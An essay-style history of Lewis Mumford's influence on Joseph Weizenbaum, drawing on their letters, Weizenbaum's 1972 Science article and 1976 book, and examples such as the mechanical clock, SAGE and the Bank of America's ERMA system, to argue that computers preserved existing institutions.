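# Lewis Mumford's Influence on Joseph Weizenbaum's Critique of Computers

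## Mumford, Weizenbaum and the letters between them

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who became one of the best-known critics of his own field. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, which many people consider the first chatbot. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in which he argued that people ought not to hand certain tasks to computers, whatever computers become able to do. Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) was an American historian and critic who had written about architecture, cities and machines since the 1920s. Mumford encouraged Weizenbaum to write the book and read the whole manuscript, and Weizenbaum thanked him for both in the preface.

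In *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, an article in *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews*, the historian Zachary Loeb (2021) reconstructs Weizenbaum's friendship with Mumford from letters Weizenbaum sent him between 1972 and 1984. The letters clearly show that Mumford mattered to Weizenbaum. It is harder to say how much of Weizenbaum's critique of computers came from Mumford, because many other people were saying similar things at the time and Weizenbaum had started saying some of them himself before the first of these letters.

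### Mumford's two kinds of technics

Mumford's first large book on technology, *Technics and Civilization* (1934), was fairly hopeful. Then his son died in the Second World War, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Mumford was criticising nuclear weapons by 1946 and the American war in Vietnam by 1965, according to the University of Notre Dame's *A Brief Biography of Lewis Mumford*. In 1959 he dismissed *Technics and Civilization* as something of a museum piece. He had assumed in 1934 that people were losing their faith in the machine, and he now thought this was wrong.

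Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since the late Neolithic. He used "technics" to mean tools and machines together with the skills and organisation around them. Democratic technics is small-scale production that relies mostly on human skill and animal energy. Even when it uses machines, the craftsman or farmer directs the work. It is weak, but it adapts well and recovers quickly. Authoritarian technics is large and centrally controlled. Mumford dated it to about the fourth millennium BC, when kings in the Near East first set thousands of people to work on a single plan. The machines that built the pyramids were made of people, organised into work armies, military armies and bureaucracies whose members were specialised, standardised and replaceable.

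These human machines broke down easily. Nine-tenths of the population worked on the land, in villages that resisted absorption, and one missing link in the chain of command could stop everything. Mumford thought the worst weakness was that the human parts had purposes of their own and sometimes disobeyed. Modern industry had finally solved that problem through automation. He called the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers the pyramid builders of his own age. But authority now lay in the system as a whole instead of in a king. Even the managers and scientists who ran the system could not escape it, so nobody could confront it as people had once confronted a tyrant.

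Mumford thought the citizens of a democracy accept this system because everybody receives a share of its goods, which is itself a democratic principle. The goods include food, housing, transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that even a small elite could once hardly obtain. In return, people must ask for nothing that the system does not provide and take everything that it does. Mumford called this a "magnificent bribe", and he thought accepting it was irreversible: "Once one opts for the system no further choice remains." He did not deny that the goods were real. He also insisted that this was a warning, not a prediction, and that the danger did not come from any particular invention. He briefly proposed cutting the system back until it left room for human choices, for instance by redesigning cities around walkers.

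### The megamachine and the computer

Mumford developed these ideas in *The Myth of the Machine* (two volumes, 1967 and 1970). He mostly dropped the earlier pair of terms and coined a new one, "megamachine", for a large social organisation that works like a machine under central command, with people as its parts. In *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail* (2018), a close reading of both volumes, Loeb notes that the megamachine includes political, economic, military, bureaucratic and royal power, so no single device or company can be one. The modern megamachine needs fewer and fewer people, because actual machinery can do the work they used to do.

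Mumford's megamachine depends on belief. His "myth of the machine" is the belief that science and technology will solve all human problems and so deserve any sacrifice. In the 1967 volume he split it into two parts, the belief that the machine is irresistible and the belief that it will do people good provided they do not oppose it. The bribe keeps the second part plausible. If that is right, arguing people out of the myth can weaken the megamachine, and someone who has built the machines, as Weizenbaum had, is unusually well placed to do so.

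Mumford was less critical of the computer as a device than of its place in the megamachine. He thought it was useful as long as the people using it stayed clear-headed and made the final decisions themselves. He also thought a computer could follow programs but never devise new ones, which AI can now do. Within the megamachine, however, he cast the "Central Computer" as a new divine king that made the ultimate decisions, with scientists as its priests. It was also the king's eye, which would eventually record everything anyone did or said, and he feared that personal autonomy would disappear along with privacy. He was writing about mainframes, and he added that this future was possible but not settled.

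Reviews of the second volume, *The Pentagon of Power*, were mixed. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books found it exasperating but worth reading, and objected that Mumford offered a critique and a warning without any real alternative. The reviewer pointed out that preindustrial societies never came close to abolishing famine, and that most of the world's people would not agree that the costs of modern technology had cancelled most of the gain. This objection is fair, because Mumford's theory of the bribe is about people who already have plenty. The reviewer also complained that Mumford's message was not new, which matters more for the question of influence. According to the review, the message joined two lines of nineteenth-century criticism, one of science and one of society, which had reached Mumford through his teacher Patrick Geddes, and it convinced readers in 1970 largely because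 they half believed it already. If so, a person could arrive at much of it without reading Mumford.

### ELIZA

Weizenbaum came to these questions from a career in computing. He was a boy when his family fled Nazi Germany, and he worked on an early computer system for banks before he joined MIT. There he wrote ELIZA to study conversation between people and machines. *ELIZA*, his 1966 paper, describes how the program looked for keywords in the user's typing, took the sentence apart around them and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. When it found no keyword, it gave an empty remark such as "I see". Weizenbaum meant the best-known version as a parody of a psychotherapist who turns the patient's statements back as questions. He expected the magic to wear off once people knew how the program worked, but it did not. His secretary knew that ELIZA understood nothing, yet when he walked in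 on her at the keyboard, she reacted as if he had interrupted a private conversation. Some psychiatrists took the parody seriously. Weizenbaum had fooled people with a program before, but Loeb argues that this time he was shocked by how willingly they went along with it.

### What the letters record

In the earliest letter that Loeb quotes, from August 1972, Weizenbaum praised Mumford as an example to others struggling to become and remain free. He had already cited Mumford in print that May, so he seems to have read Mumford before they became friends. He suggested as much in November 1974, when he compared Mumford's thought to a lighthouse whose beam a lost sailor relies on long before he has anything to do with its keeper.

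Many of the early letters are progress reports on the book. In November 1973 Weizenbaum wrote that he was as frightened of the task as a layman asked to perform surgery. He worried that technological metaphors had such a hold on his colleagues that they would not take in what he had to tell them, much as people refuse to believe reports of atrocities until it is too late to prevent them. He sent Mumford draft after draft. He also wrote about politics, and when Nixon resigned in August 1974, he worried that Americans would think their troubles were over. That September he wrote that he had only carried a lamp into a dark fortress, and added that Mumford considered this important. By November he could report that graduate students in AI had read the manuscript, which criticizes people like them, and had agreed that its subject ought at least to be on the agenda.

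In the preface, Weizenbaum called Mumford "that grand old man" and credited him with convincing him that it sometimes matters when a member of the scientific establishment says what humanists "have been shouting for ages". This argument concerns who should speak and leaves open what he should say, though it implies that much of the message already existed. Mumford was nearly eighty and had been delivering it for decades. Readers could dismiss him as an outsider to computing, which they could not do with Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA.

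In a March 1976 letter to Mumford, Weizenbaum described an encounter with John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy disliked Weizenbaum's book but could find nothing wrong with it except the style, though McCarthy's published review raised several other objections. McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of having learned to write from Lewis Mumford, and was puzzled that this pleased him so much. Weizenbaum also called McCarthy a founding cardinal of the "artificial intelligence priesthood". He may have been jokingly borrowing from Mumford, who had called scientists a new priesthood, but other people also described computer experts that way at the time. More hopefully, Weizenbaum wrote that colleagues had been thanking him in private for saying what they had not dared to say in public, which he took as proof of how powerful an example can be.

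The hope did not last. In April 1976 Weizenbaum reported that he had defended Mumford against an attack by the historian Melvin Kranzberg, and claimed not to be particularly upset, which Loeb finds hard to believe. In October 1977 he was trying not to become a "true believer" in his own scepticism. Five months later he wrote that the world seemed to be getting worse exponentially while his own efforts could grow only linearly. In January 1984 he asked which holes in the dam a man with ten fingers ought to plug. On Loeb's reading, Weizenbaum first turned to Mumford to learn how to be a public critic, and later to learn how to bear it when nobody listened. Weizenbaum's book ends with an appeal to individuals to find the courage to say no, but the reviewer for The New York Review of Books had given a reason to expect this outcome. The reviewer argued that scientists could refuse particular projects,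 and perhaps should, but that individual scientists have little power over how a society uses technology, because that is a political decision.

This evidence comes only from Weizenbaum's side of the correspondence. Mumford's letters to him do not survive, and their visits and telephone calls left little trace. We therefore know what Weizenbaum believed he owed to Mumford, but not what Mumford proposed, which pages of the drafts he objected to, or whether Weizenbaum rewrote any of them. People also tend to be generous in crediting someone they revere when they write to that person. Loeb uses the letters to argue that Weizenbaum belonged to a "community of criticism" and was not a lone prophet. The argument is persuasive, but membership in such a community is a looser relationship than that of pupil to teacher.

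### What Weizenbaum thought before 1972

Weizenbaum was already sceptical about AI in 1962, when he published "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", a short paper on a strategy for the board game gomoku. The paper opens with half a page of caustic remarks about AI, according to an article on the technology site HackerNoon.

A symposium in 1965 is better evidence. The RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American military, invited a dozen or so computing specialists to discuss their profession's problems. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, said that he wanted to know whether a problem was worth doing before he spent his life on it, and that he had refused some. He later added that doctors in large hospitals have to cooperate with the organisation but can still decline to spend their lives on things they think wrong. Weizenbaum took up the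 difference between work that is not worthwhile and work that is wrong. He said that medicine has to be a profession because doctors deal with dangerous things, and that computer people deal with dangerous instruments too. He thought they needed a standard that could lead one of them to say "I will not do this". He recalled that the atomic scientists felt after 1945 that they had known sin, and he guessed that computer people might one day publish a bulletin of their own with the clock at five minutes to twelve.

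He also described a case that would fit in the 1976 book. Somebody writes a program that turns a job applicant's psychological tests into a profile. The first personnel manager to use it knows the weights it uses and also talks to the applicant before deciding. A year or so later the programmer and the manager have both left. The new manager has no idea how the program works but hires by the profile because that is the easiest way to justify a decision to his superiors. Weizenbaum called the result "the inhuman use of human beings", an evident play on *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book by the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener. He did not mention Mumford in any of these remarks, though Mumford's essay on authoritarian technics had appeared the year before. The apparent influences are Hamming, who was in the room, and Wiener.

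So Weizenbaum was already urging programmers to refuse some work seven years before the earliest letter that Loeb quotes. In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, an interview for MIT's student newspaper, ben-Aaron (1985) attributed Weizenbaum's decision to write a whole book to the public's reaction to ELIZA. That is compatible with the preface, since he could have found his subject through ELIZA and drawn the courage to write about it from Mumford.

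Mumford was also only one of several writers Weizenbaum drew on. Near the start of the book, Weizenbaum listed writers who had worried about the unchecked advance of science and technology: Mumford, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the historian Theodore Roszak, the physician and essayist Alex Comfort and the economist Kenneth Boulding. He also drew on Max Horkheimer, the philosopher who led the Frankfurt School of social theory, and on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, a former member of the school. Their ideas overlap a great deal. Lybeck, in *The critical theory of Lewis Mumford*, finds that Mumford shares the themes of domination, alienation and narrowed knowledge with the Frankfurt School. Fromm wrote about the megamachine in a 1968 book. An idea of Mumford's could therefore have reached Weizenbaum through Fromm, and an idea that looks like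 Mumford's could have come from Horkheimer. Several of these writers, like Weizenbaum himself, were Jews who had escaped from Nazi Germany, and they did not need to read Mumford to know that efficient organisation can serve terrible ends.

### Three kinds of influence

The best evidence of a debt to Mumford is a cited borrowing, where Weizenbaum uses an idea and names Mumford as its source. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), published in *Science* in May 1972, is the clearest early case. In it Weizenbaum complained that people had handed over to technology the duty to formulate questions, and he cited *The Pentagon of Power* for the phrase "Myth of the Machine". He later did something similar with Mumford's history of the clock. Even a citation needs checking, though. Mumford's myth is a belief about what science and technology will do for people, whereas Weizenbaum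 used the phrase for a related but different complaint, about technological metaphors that pervade the way people think.

The preface and most of the letters show that Mumford encouraged Weizenbaum. He read the drafts, told Weizenbaum that the work was important and persuaded him that an insider ought to speak. The evidence for this is good, since Weizenbaum volunteered it in print. Mumford's encouragement helps explain why Weizenbaum wrote the book, but it explains much less of the book's content.

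The remaining cases are mere resemblances, in which the two men agree but no document connects the passages. In 1964 Mumford wrote that "life cannot be delegated". In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that people ought not to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knows how to make computers wise. The statements sound similar, but Mumford was talking about people who surrender their autonomy to an entire system, whereas Weizenbaum was talking about particular jobs and the programmers who might decline them. He had been talking about such programmers since 1965.

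## The clock, the computer and the questions people stop asking

Weizenbaum took a phrase from Mumford for his 1972 article in *Science* and a history of the clock for the first chapter of his 1976 book. He developed most of the surrounding argument himself.

### "Do we need these things?"

Weizenbaum opened the 1972 article with a parody of the usual essay on computers and society. In such an essay, the writer praises what computers have done, admits that large data banks threaten privacy and automation threatens jobs, and explains how clever engineering will remove both dangers. The writer ends by asking for more money for computer research.

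Just after citing *The Pentagon of Power*, Weizenbaum returned to the data banks. He thought sensible people were right to see a threat in data banks and enormous computer networks, but that they were letting technology determine which question they asked about it. He contrasted the question a simple man might ask, "Do we need these things?", with the technological question, "what electronic wizardry will make them safe?" He wrote that "whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers." The technological question assumes that somebody will build the data banks. Engineers can make real progress on it, and the more they make, the less reason there seems to be to return to the simple man's question.

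Weizenbaum writes as if technology asks the questions, which hides the engineers, managers and officials who do. It is also reasonable to ask how to make a data bank safe once people have decided that they need it. His complaint applies only where nobody made that decision, and the article doesn't name a data bank where this happened.

Weizenbaum gave a better example in his 1985 interview. When ben-Aaron asked what role computers should have in education, he wondered why nobody asks the same about bicycles. Ben-Aaron's question assumed that the computer must be good for something in schools. He called the computer "a solution looking for a problem" and described people from medicine, law and education coming to MIT to find out which of their problems it would solve. He would have first asked what schools are for. He put command of one's own language first, then an entry into the culture,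 then enough mathematics and science to live in a scientific society. He would ask whether a computer suited any of the urgent problems only after setting those priorities.

Weizenbaum said that even if computers raised reading scores, people would still have to ask why Johnny can't read, and they might find that he comes to school hungry because the school no longer serves breakfast. It is more comfortable to fill schools with computers and feel that one is helping. This example is stronger than the data banks because the neglected problem is concrete. Weizenbaum didn't rule out both feeding Johnny and buying the computer. He wanted research on computer-aided education to continue, as long as researchers did not experiment on whole generations of children.

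Mumford's part in this argument is small, and the contrast between the two questions seems to be Weizenbaum's own. Weizenbaum cites *The Pentagon of Power* without a page number, though his next note gives exact pages for a book by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Still, the myth of the machine helps explain why people accept the wrong question, because anyone who believes that technology will solve every problem has a reason to put every problem in a form that technology can solve.

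Weizenbaum's other example was Simon, who had written that a man, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", and that most of the apparent complexity of his behaviour comes from his environment. Weizenbaum objected that this framing rules out in advance any understanding of a person as an autonomous being with deeply held values. "How does one insult a machine?" he asked. He wanted to reject the question of whether the brain is merely a machine, because people who accept it soon end up arguing about what computers can do in principle. This example is less convincing than the data banks, because whether simple laws govern human behaviour is a factual question, and disliking it does not answer it.

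Weizenbaum also saw some good in technical ways of thinking. He wrote that the idea of computation was becoming a genuine metaphor, which lets people ask new questions about many subjects. He objected when lazy minds used it to explain everything.

### Eating by the clock

The first chapter of the 1976 book, which also exists in Portuguese as *Computadores, Ferramentas, e Razão Humana* (Weizenbaum, 1991), relies on Mumford much more heavily. It begins with what Weizenbaum called prosthetic machines, which extend the human body. Cranes and steam shovels add to people's strength, microscopes and telescopes to their senses, and spears, radios and vehicles to their reach. People also learn from these machines that they can remake themselves. But Weizenbaum thought that people had to perceive nature differently before modern science could arise, and that more power over nature could not explain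 its rise. He thought this change began with how people perceived time, in about the fourteenth century.

Until then people had told the time by events. Morning was when the farmer yoked the oxen, a short while was the time it took to boil some water, and a season began when certain birds left. They saw time as a repeating cycle. According to Weizenbaum, people who thought like this could not have understood the idea that each part of nature obeys laws that can be written as functions of time. He pointed to the equation F = ma, which schoolchildren learn. The *a* stands for acceleration, the rate at which velocity changes with time, so the equation makes sense only to someone who thinks of time as a quantity.

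To explain how people came to think that way, Weizenbaum quoted at length from *Technics and Civilization*. Mumford held that the clock, not the steam engine, was the key machine of the industrial age. He traced its influence to the Benedictine monasteries, which ran on a strict timetable of prayer. Henderson notes in *Laying the Groundwork for The Machine*, a summary of Mumford's argument, that a seventh-century papal bull ordered the monasteries to ring their bells seven times a day. Mechanical clocks appeared in the thirteenth century. Bell towers then spread the monks' regularity to the towns, where workers and merchants learned to count time and eventually to ration it. Weizenbaum regarded as crucial Mumford's observation that the clock, by separating time from human events, helped people to believe in an independent world of measurable sequences, the world that science describes.

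Weizenbaum then added an account of what kind of machine a clock is, which he did not take from Mumford. A clock produces hours and minutes and does not extend anybody's muscles or senses, so it is not prosthetic. He called it an autonomous machine, meaning that once started, it runs on an internal model of some part of the world, in this case the planetary system. Plenty of automatic machines can run for a long time, but most need someone to set them up for a task, and then sensors or operators to guide them. Weizenbaum thought clocks were the first autonomous machines and the only important ones before the computer. He had already drawn this distinction in the 1972 article, with the clock as an example and without mentioning Mumford, so he probably worked it out himself and fitted Mumford's history to it later.

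Weizenbaum's description of the clock as a model of the planets has historical support, although a kitchen clock's hands follow only the apparent daily motion of the sun. People probably built the first mechanical clocks to power working models of the heavens, as Perez Alvarez (2015) argues in *The role of the mechanical clock in medieval science*, and public clocks later spread the habit of counting equal hours.

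Weizenbaum next argued in the chapter that once people lived by the clock, they ate when its hands reached certain marks, not when they were hungry, and they went to bed and got up the same way. They were responding to the state of a model instead of their own bodies, the sun or the cock's crow. He concluded that the clock had created a new reality, which he thought was poorer because it depended on rejecting the direct experiences that had made up the old one.

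Scientific instruments took this further. Scientists turned the position of a pointer into a number, and eventually an experience seemed legitimate only if someone could express it in numbers. Weizenbaum quoted the statistician Karl Pearson, who wrote in 1892 that scientists must above all try to eliminate themselves from their judgments. Weizenbaum took this as an invitation to become a machine. The computer therefore arrived in a culture that already trusted models and numbers more than experience, and unlike a clock it can run a model of almost anything. Near the end of the chapter, Weizenbaum returns to the complaint about questions, arguing that managers who base decisions on a computer system believe they are still deciding, although the system allows only certain kinds of question.

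Carr (2008), in *Eliza's World*, an essay written after Weizenbaum's death, largely agreed that the new reality was poorer, and warned that people are moving ever further from direct experience and starting to see themselves in the computer's terms. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine replied by replacing "computer" with "printing" in a passage from Weizenbaum's book, which still made sense. Printing and writing displaced an older, oral way of thinking, and Kelly believes that people were better off for it, even though they lost something. His point applies to the clock too, because Weizenbaum described what clock time leaves out but barely considered what it added. Sailors, for instance, could eventually use accurate clocks to work out their longitude, as Landes (2003) points out in *Clocks & the wealth of nations*.

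### What historians say about Mumford's clock

The historian Gerhard Dohrn-van Rossum studied the archives of European cities for his history of the hour and found that several parts of Mumford's account were wrong. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review summarizes his findings in detail. Monks cared about the order of their prayers and when the sequence began, and much less about how long each part lasted. Medieval people divided the daylight into twelve hours whatever the season, so an hour was longer in summer than in winter. Dohrn-van Rossum therefore rejects Mumford's picture of monastic timekeeping as mechanical. Equal hours became practical only with the escapement, the part of a mechanical clock that regulates its movement, and nobody knows who invented it.

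The clock did not bring scientific thinking with it either. Public clocks spread quickly in the 1370s, largely because cities did not want less prestige than rivals that already had one, and by 1400 every city that cared about its prestige owned one. Yet measuring time by machine played a minimal role in science until the seventeenth century, well after torturers had eagerly adopted it. This is awkward for Weizenbaum, who dated the great change in people's perception of time to about the fourteenth century, though he also wrote that the clock took centuries to have its full effect and needed many other causes.

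Other scholars agree more with Mumford. Moore's 2025 thesis finds that the Benedictine timetable was mainly meant for prayerful discipline and sometimes followed the sunrise, but that monastic rules also gave moral value to measured time. Landes wrote that the mechanical clock made the modern world and gave the West its lead over the rest of the world. He added that the clock was part of a wider Western openness to knowledge and exploration, which makes it one cause among several.

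*Time for Growth* (Boerner and Severgnini, 2015) tested statistically whether European cities that installed public clocks early went on to grow faster. Cities that bought clocks might have been thriving anyway, so the two economists used repeated solar eclipses, which encouraged clock adoption but were not a result of prosperity. Eclipses had made people curious about the motion of the stars and so about astronomical instruments. A later version of the paper reports significantly higher population in the early adopters, especially between 1500 and 1700. The long delay fits Weizenbaum's remark about centuries, but population figures don't measure whether people had stopped noticing that they were hungry.

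Weizenbaum's conclusion about computers does not depend on most of this history. He had made his argument about questions in 1972 without mentioning monasteries. The clock serves as a precedent, a case in which people came to treat a model as more real than what it modelled, and it can be useful even if Mumford had some of the dates and causes wrong. But Mumford's own story counts against the claim that a machine did this to people, because the monks followed a timetable, and ignored their hunger when a rule required it, before anyone had a mechanical clock.

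Dohrn-van Rossum's evidence suggests a better version of Weizenbaum's argument. Universities had once defined a course by the books a student had to master, and they began to define it by hours as well. Church authorities limited the length of sermons. Hours were a crude measure of learning or piety, but officials could tell whether someone had broken a rule about time more easily than they could judge the quality of the teaching. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, this ease of enforcement was a central reason the new hours spread. People in authority chose a number over a judgment because the number was easier to defend. Weizenbaum's personnel manager of 1965, who hired by a computer profile he did not understand, had done the same.

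### Kranzberg's charge

In the spring of 1976, at a conference on American technology, Weizenbaum heard the objection that Mumford gave machines too much credit. The Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology held the conference to mark the country's bicentennial, and Pickett (1977) edited the proceedings, *Technology at the Turning Point*. One speaker, the historian Melvin Kranzberg, had been attacking Mumford for years. In his review of the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, Kranzberg had asked whether something had gone wrong with technology "or just the prophet". At the conference he spoke against the "enemies of technology", singled out Mumford and called him a technological determinist. Technological determinists believe that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes, whatever people want.

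Weizenbaum described his reply in a letter to Mumford that April. He thought talk of enemies let enthusiasts avoid answering their critics. The charge of determinism did not account for Mumford's lifelong search for other kinds of technology, which would have been pointless if people had no choice, or for the fact that people create some systems to remake society. Weizenbaum accused Kranzberg of a "very neat trick", crediting every benefit to the essence of technology and blaming every harm on human weakness.

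Weizenbaum was describing his opponent, Kranzberg, to the man Kranzberg had attacked, and Kranzberg had some grounds for the charge. Mumford had written that no choice remains once people opt for the system. Weizenbaum had written that a clock created a new reality and that technology asks questions. Taken literally, these sentences are deterministic. But Mumford's sentence starts with people opting for the system, and four years before the conference Weizenbaum had denied that technology is inevitable.

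Weizenbaum ended the 1972 article by arguing that the belief that technology determines what happens next, and that individuals are powerless to intervene, is self-fulfilling. He took computer networks and speech recognition as examples, and suspected that governments would use speech recognition mainly to spy on private conversations. Anyone who called these systems inevitable, he argued, either thought that society had already lost control of its technology or had adopted the immoral position that "if I don't do it, someone else will". In 1985 he told ben-Aaron that the belief that science and technology are autonomous was "profoundly false" and that people held it because it was comfortable.

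He was equally critical of the view that tools are neutral. In an ideal society, he said in the same interview, nobody could know whether a new helicopter would be used as a gunship or to rescue people from a mountain pass. In his own society, he said, it was obvious that the armed forces would take up any new invention like the computer. That prediction is based on who has money and power, and it does not require machines to have a logic of their own.

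Weizenbaum also thought that people can freely make a choice they cannot later undo. In a passage from the clock chapter that Carr quotes, he warned that bringing computers into complex human activities "may constitute an irreversible commitment". On this view, people should ask before installing a system whether they need it.

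## The computer as a conservative force

According to Weizenbaum, American managers said that the computer had arrived just in time, because without it the banks could not have found enough staff, the armed forces could not have supplied and directed troops all over the world, and the stock exchanges could not have kept trading. In the first chapter of his 1976 book, Weizenbaum wrote that it had arrived in time to save America's social and political institutions "very nearly intact", when people might otherwise have had to rebuild them or let them fail. In 1985 he called the computer "a fundamentally conservative force". He meant that it preserved institutions and kept power where it already was, and was not referring to party politics.

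### The limits of a human organisation

Weizenbaum accepted that in the years after the war many organisations were approaching the limits of what their staff could handle. He pictured bank clerks frantically sorting growing piles of cheques in the middle of the night to meet a legal deadline for clearing them. An organisation in this position can look for a faster way to do the same work. It can also change the work, give it up or reorganise itself, for instance by splitting into smaller units. When people reorganised themselves like this instead of relying on a new device, Weizenbaum called it a social invention.

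Because computers offered speed, institutions no longer felt pressure to consider anything else. They survived and became more rigid. They also built computers into so many of their vital parts that removing the machines would have wrecked the institutions. Weizenbaum admitted that calling such a computer indispensable is almost a tautology, but he thought people wrongly concluded that the institution could never have managed without one. If every computer suddenly vanished, he wrote, much of the industrial world would fall into confusion and possibly chaos, but only because governments and businesses had adopted computers so eagerly and uncritically.

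Weizenbaum drew his evidence from the Second World War. The United States had coordinated much of its industry to feed, clothe, arm and transport armies across the world without digital computers. The Manhattan Project had also built the atomic bomb without them, although it probably needed more computation than astronomers had done in all the centuries before. Weizenbaum thought managing the project was comparable to managing the Apollo programme, which most people in 1976 believed impossible without computers. In a footnote he added that the Nazis had controlled the German people and transported millions to the death camps without computers, but that if they had owned them, everyone would now believe that only computers could have made this possible.

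The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("Aged Badly"), points out that large projects of this kind often employed large numbers of human computers, most of them women, to do vast amounts of arithmetic. Weizenbaum does not mention these people, or the fact that machines have since relieved others of such work. The omission does not refute him, since the arithmetic still got done without digital computers, but it reveals a problem in his argument. If a government could run a project as large and centralised as the Manhattan Project with human clerks, a bank could presumably have hired more clerks too. His evidence that institutions did not need computers is therefore also evidence that they might have stayed much the same without them.

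Weizenbaum partly anticipated this. He thought only that the banks and the stock exchanges could not have developed as they did without computers, not that they would have collapsed. This claim is easier to believe, but it leaves open whether they would have developed in a better way.

### Air defence, cars and welfare

Weizenbaum took the idea of an internal limit on speed from Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who directed the development of SAGE, the American air defence system. In 1947 Forrester wrote a memorandum for the Navy on using digital computers as automatic combat information centres. In 1961 he thought that fewer than five officers in 1947 would have accepted that a machine could analyse the available information, assign weapons and issue commands. In the decade after 1947, air combat became too fast for people to pass information to each other in time, whatever the supposed advantages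 of human judgment. Forrester wrote that this inability to act provided the incentive to use computers.

Weizenbaum thought the same incentive could have led people to invent new organisations with new missions, such as helping peoples with different interests to live together. Instead, the Air Force got SAGE. American planners then had to assume the other side had a similar system, so they designed weapons to get past it. Next they had to assume the other side had those weapons too, and so on, until both sides had missiles with several warheads and other missiles to shoot them down.

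The history of SAGE fits Weizenbaum's case better than Forrester's account does. Whirlwind, the computer on which SAGE was based, began as a Navy flight simulator, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Many Careers of Jay Forrester* (2015). The Navy eventually stopped paying for it, but the Air Force began funding it after the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in 1949. In Concord Free Public Library's *Dr. Jay Forrester*, Forrester recalls that he and his colleagues began to see the opportunity for combat information centres while working in MIT's Digital Computer Laboratory. So the engineers had their solution before the Air Force would pay for it. But the pressure came from a Soviet bomb, and reorganising the American armed forces could not have removed it, so Weizenbaum's alternative also depended on the Soviet Union.

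Weizenbaum's car example is weaker. Manufacturers used computers to control the flow of parts to their assembly lines so buyers could choose among millions of trivial combinations of options. He would have preferred a choice of about a hundred cars that really differed, or fewer private cars and more buses, trains and walking. But without computers, a manufacturer whose staff couldn't manage so many combinations could have offered fewer, and it isn't clear why this would have led anyone to build railways instead.

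Welfare is a more serious case. A central agency with millions of claimants has to monitor their payments and other income for signs of fraud, which is more than a human staff can easily do. Weizenbaum suggested that if neighbourhoods or natural regions had run welfare, people could have administered it using their own judgment. Governments used computers to centralise it instead. Without computers, he wrote, "perhaps someone might have thought" of removing much of the need for welfare, for example with a negative income tax, under which people on low incomes receive money from the government instead of paying tax. Once the agencies had built their enormous computer systems, some people had an interest in keeping them, even if good reasons for change accumulated later.

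Many people had already thought of a negative income tax. Time's *Welfare and Illfare*, an essay that appeared before Weizenbaum's book, describes it as one of the automatic income supplements that welfare activists really wanted. The activists wanted to stretch the existing system until it became so expensive that the country had to look for an alternative. Like Weizenbaum, they relied on the idea that an institution under enough strain has to change. But they expected the strain to come from cost, and a computer can reduce the cost of administering benefits without reducing the cost of the benefits themselves.

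Time also doubted that a negative income tax would need as little administration as its supporters sometimes claimed. The government would have to know what everybody earned, which would seem to require a large central computer. Only Weizenbaum's other proposal, welfare run by neighbourhoods, conflicts with central computing.

### Cheques at the Bank of America

Weizenbaum gave his clearest example in the interview with ben-Aaron. In about 1960 the population was growing quickly, and banks expected many more cheques. They brought in computers, which he thought revolutionised banking only superficially. Without computers, the banks might have had to decentralise or divide themselves into regions. Instead, they could leave the system unchanged, so power stayed where it was or even became more solid.

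Weizenbaum had helped to bring this about. Around 1956 he joined ERMA, a General Electric project to build a computer system for the Bank of America. In *Weizenbaum interview May94* (Lee, 1994), he recalls that he was in charge of programming and invented the machine's instruction set, the list of basic operations it could perform. He built a sorting method into the hardware because the bank had to sort so often. He thought the most important member of the team after the director was Jay Levinthal, the system's architect, who knew when the cheques would arrive, how much time the machine would have for them and what had to happen to them afterwards. The bank also sent its own people to work with the engineers.

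These recollections show how a computer system can preserve an institution without anyone intending it. The engineers took the bank's routine as their specification. They were busy with mechanical problems, and nobody on the project had any reason to ask whether the bank should organise itself differently. Weizenbaum doubted that a machine could sort cheques that customers had crumpled, stapled or perhaps put through the wash. Then the president of General Electric crumpled a cheque, stepped on it and put it back among the others, and the machine processed it.

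Ben-Aaron asked Weizenbaum whether he had been concerned about the social effects at the time. "Not in the slightest," he said. The problems were hard, and working on them was "a whale of a lot of fun". He began to see things differently only after about ten years at MIT, a period that included the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War. He knew how German academics had behaved under Hitler and could not sit by while his own university behaved the same way.

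None of this shows that the Bank of America would have broken itself up without computers. Each regional office would have had fewer cheques to sort, but customers would have written just as many in total. Banks might also have found a mechanical solution simpler than a computer. Weizenbaum writes in the 1976 chapter that many American businesses already had rooms full of machines that punched, sorted and tabulated cards. These machines were slow and could perform only one operation at a time on a deck of cards, but an institution that wanted to stay as it was could have bought more of them.

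### How much of this came from Mumford

Weizenbaum's warning about irreversible commitments resembles Mumford's remark that no further choice remains once one opts for the system, but the two men explain the loss of choice differently. Mumford thought people accepted authoritarian technics because they received a share of its goods. In Weizenbaum's account, that share hardly matters, because an organisation loses its choice by making its vital parts depend on a machine. His claim is narrower than Mumford's and easier to check, since engineers can find out what would stop working if a bank switched off its computers.

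Mumford's idea that automation cured the weakness of machines made of people is closer to Weizenbaum's argument. Weizenbaum's bank clerks and air defence crews also limit what a large organisation can do until computers replace them. However, Mumford was most interested in people who disobey, whereas Weizenbaum was writing about people who are too slow, an idea he took from Forrester.

In this part of the chapter Weizenbaum cites Forrester and the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote that every thinker puts some part of an apparently stable world in peril and that nobody can predict what will replace it. He cites Mumford only for the clock. His argument about institutions therefore resembles Mumford's but is not borrowed from it. Mumford read the drafts and may have encouraged the argument, but Weizenbaum could also draw on his years on the ERMA project. Their emphasis also differed, since Mumford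 feared that computers would complete a new megamachine, while Weizenbaum complained that they had rescued old institutions.

### Did computers strengthen the people in charge?

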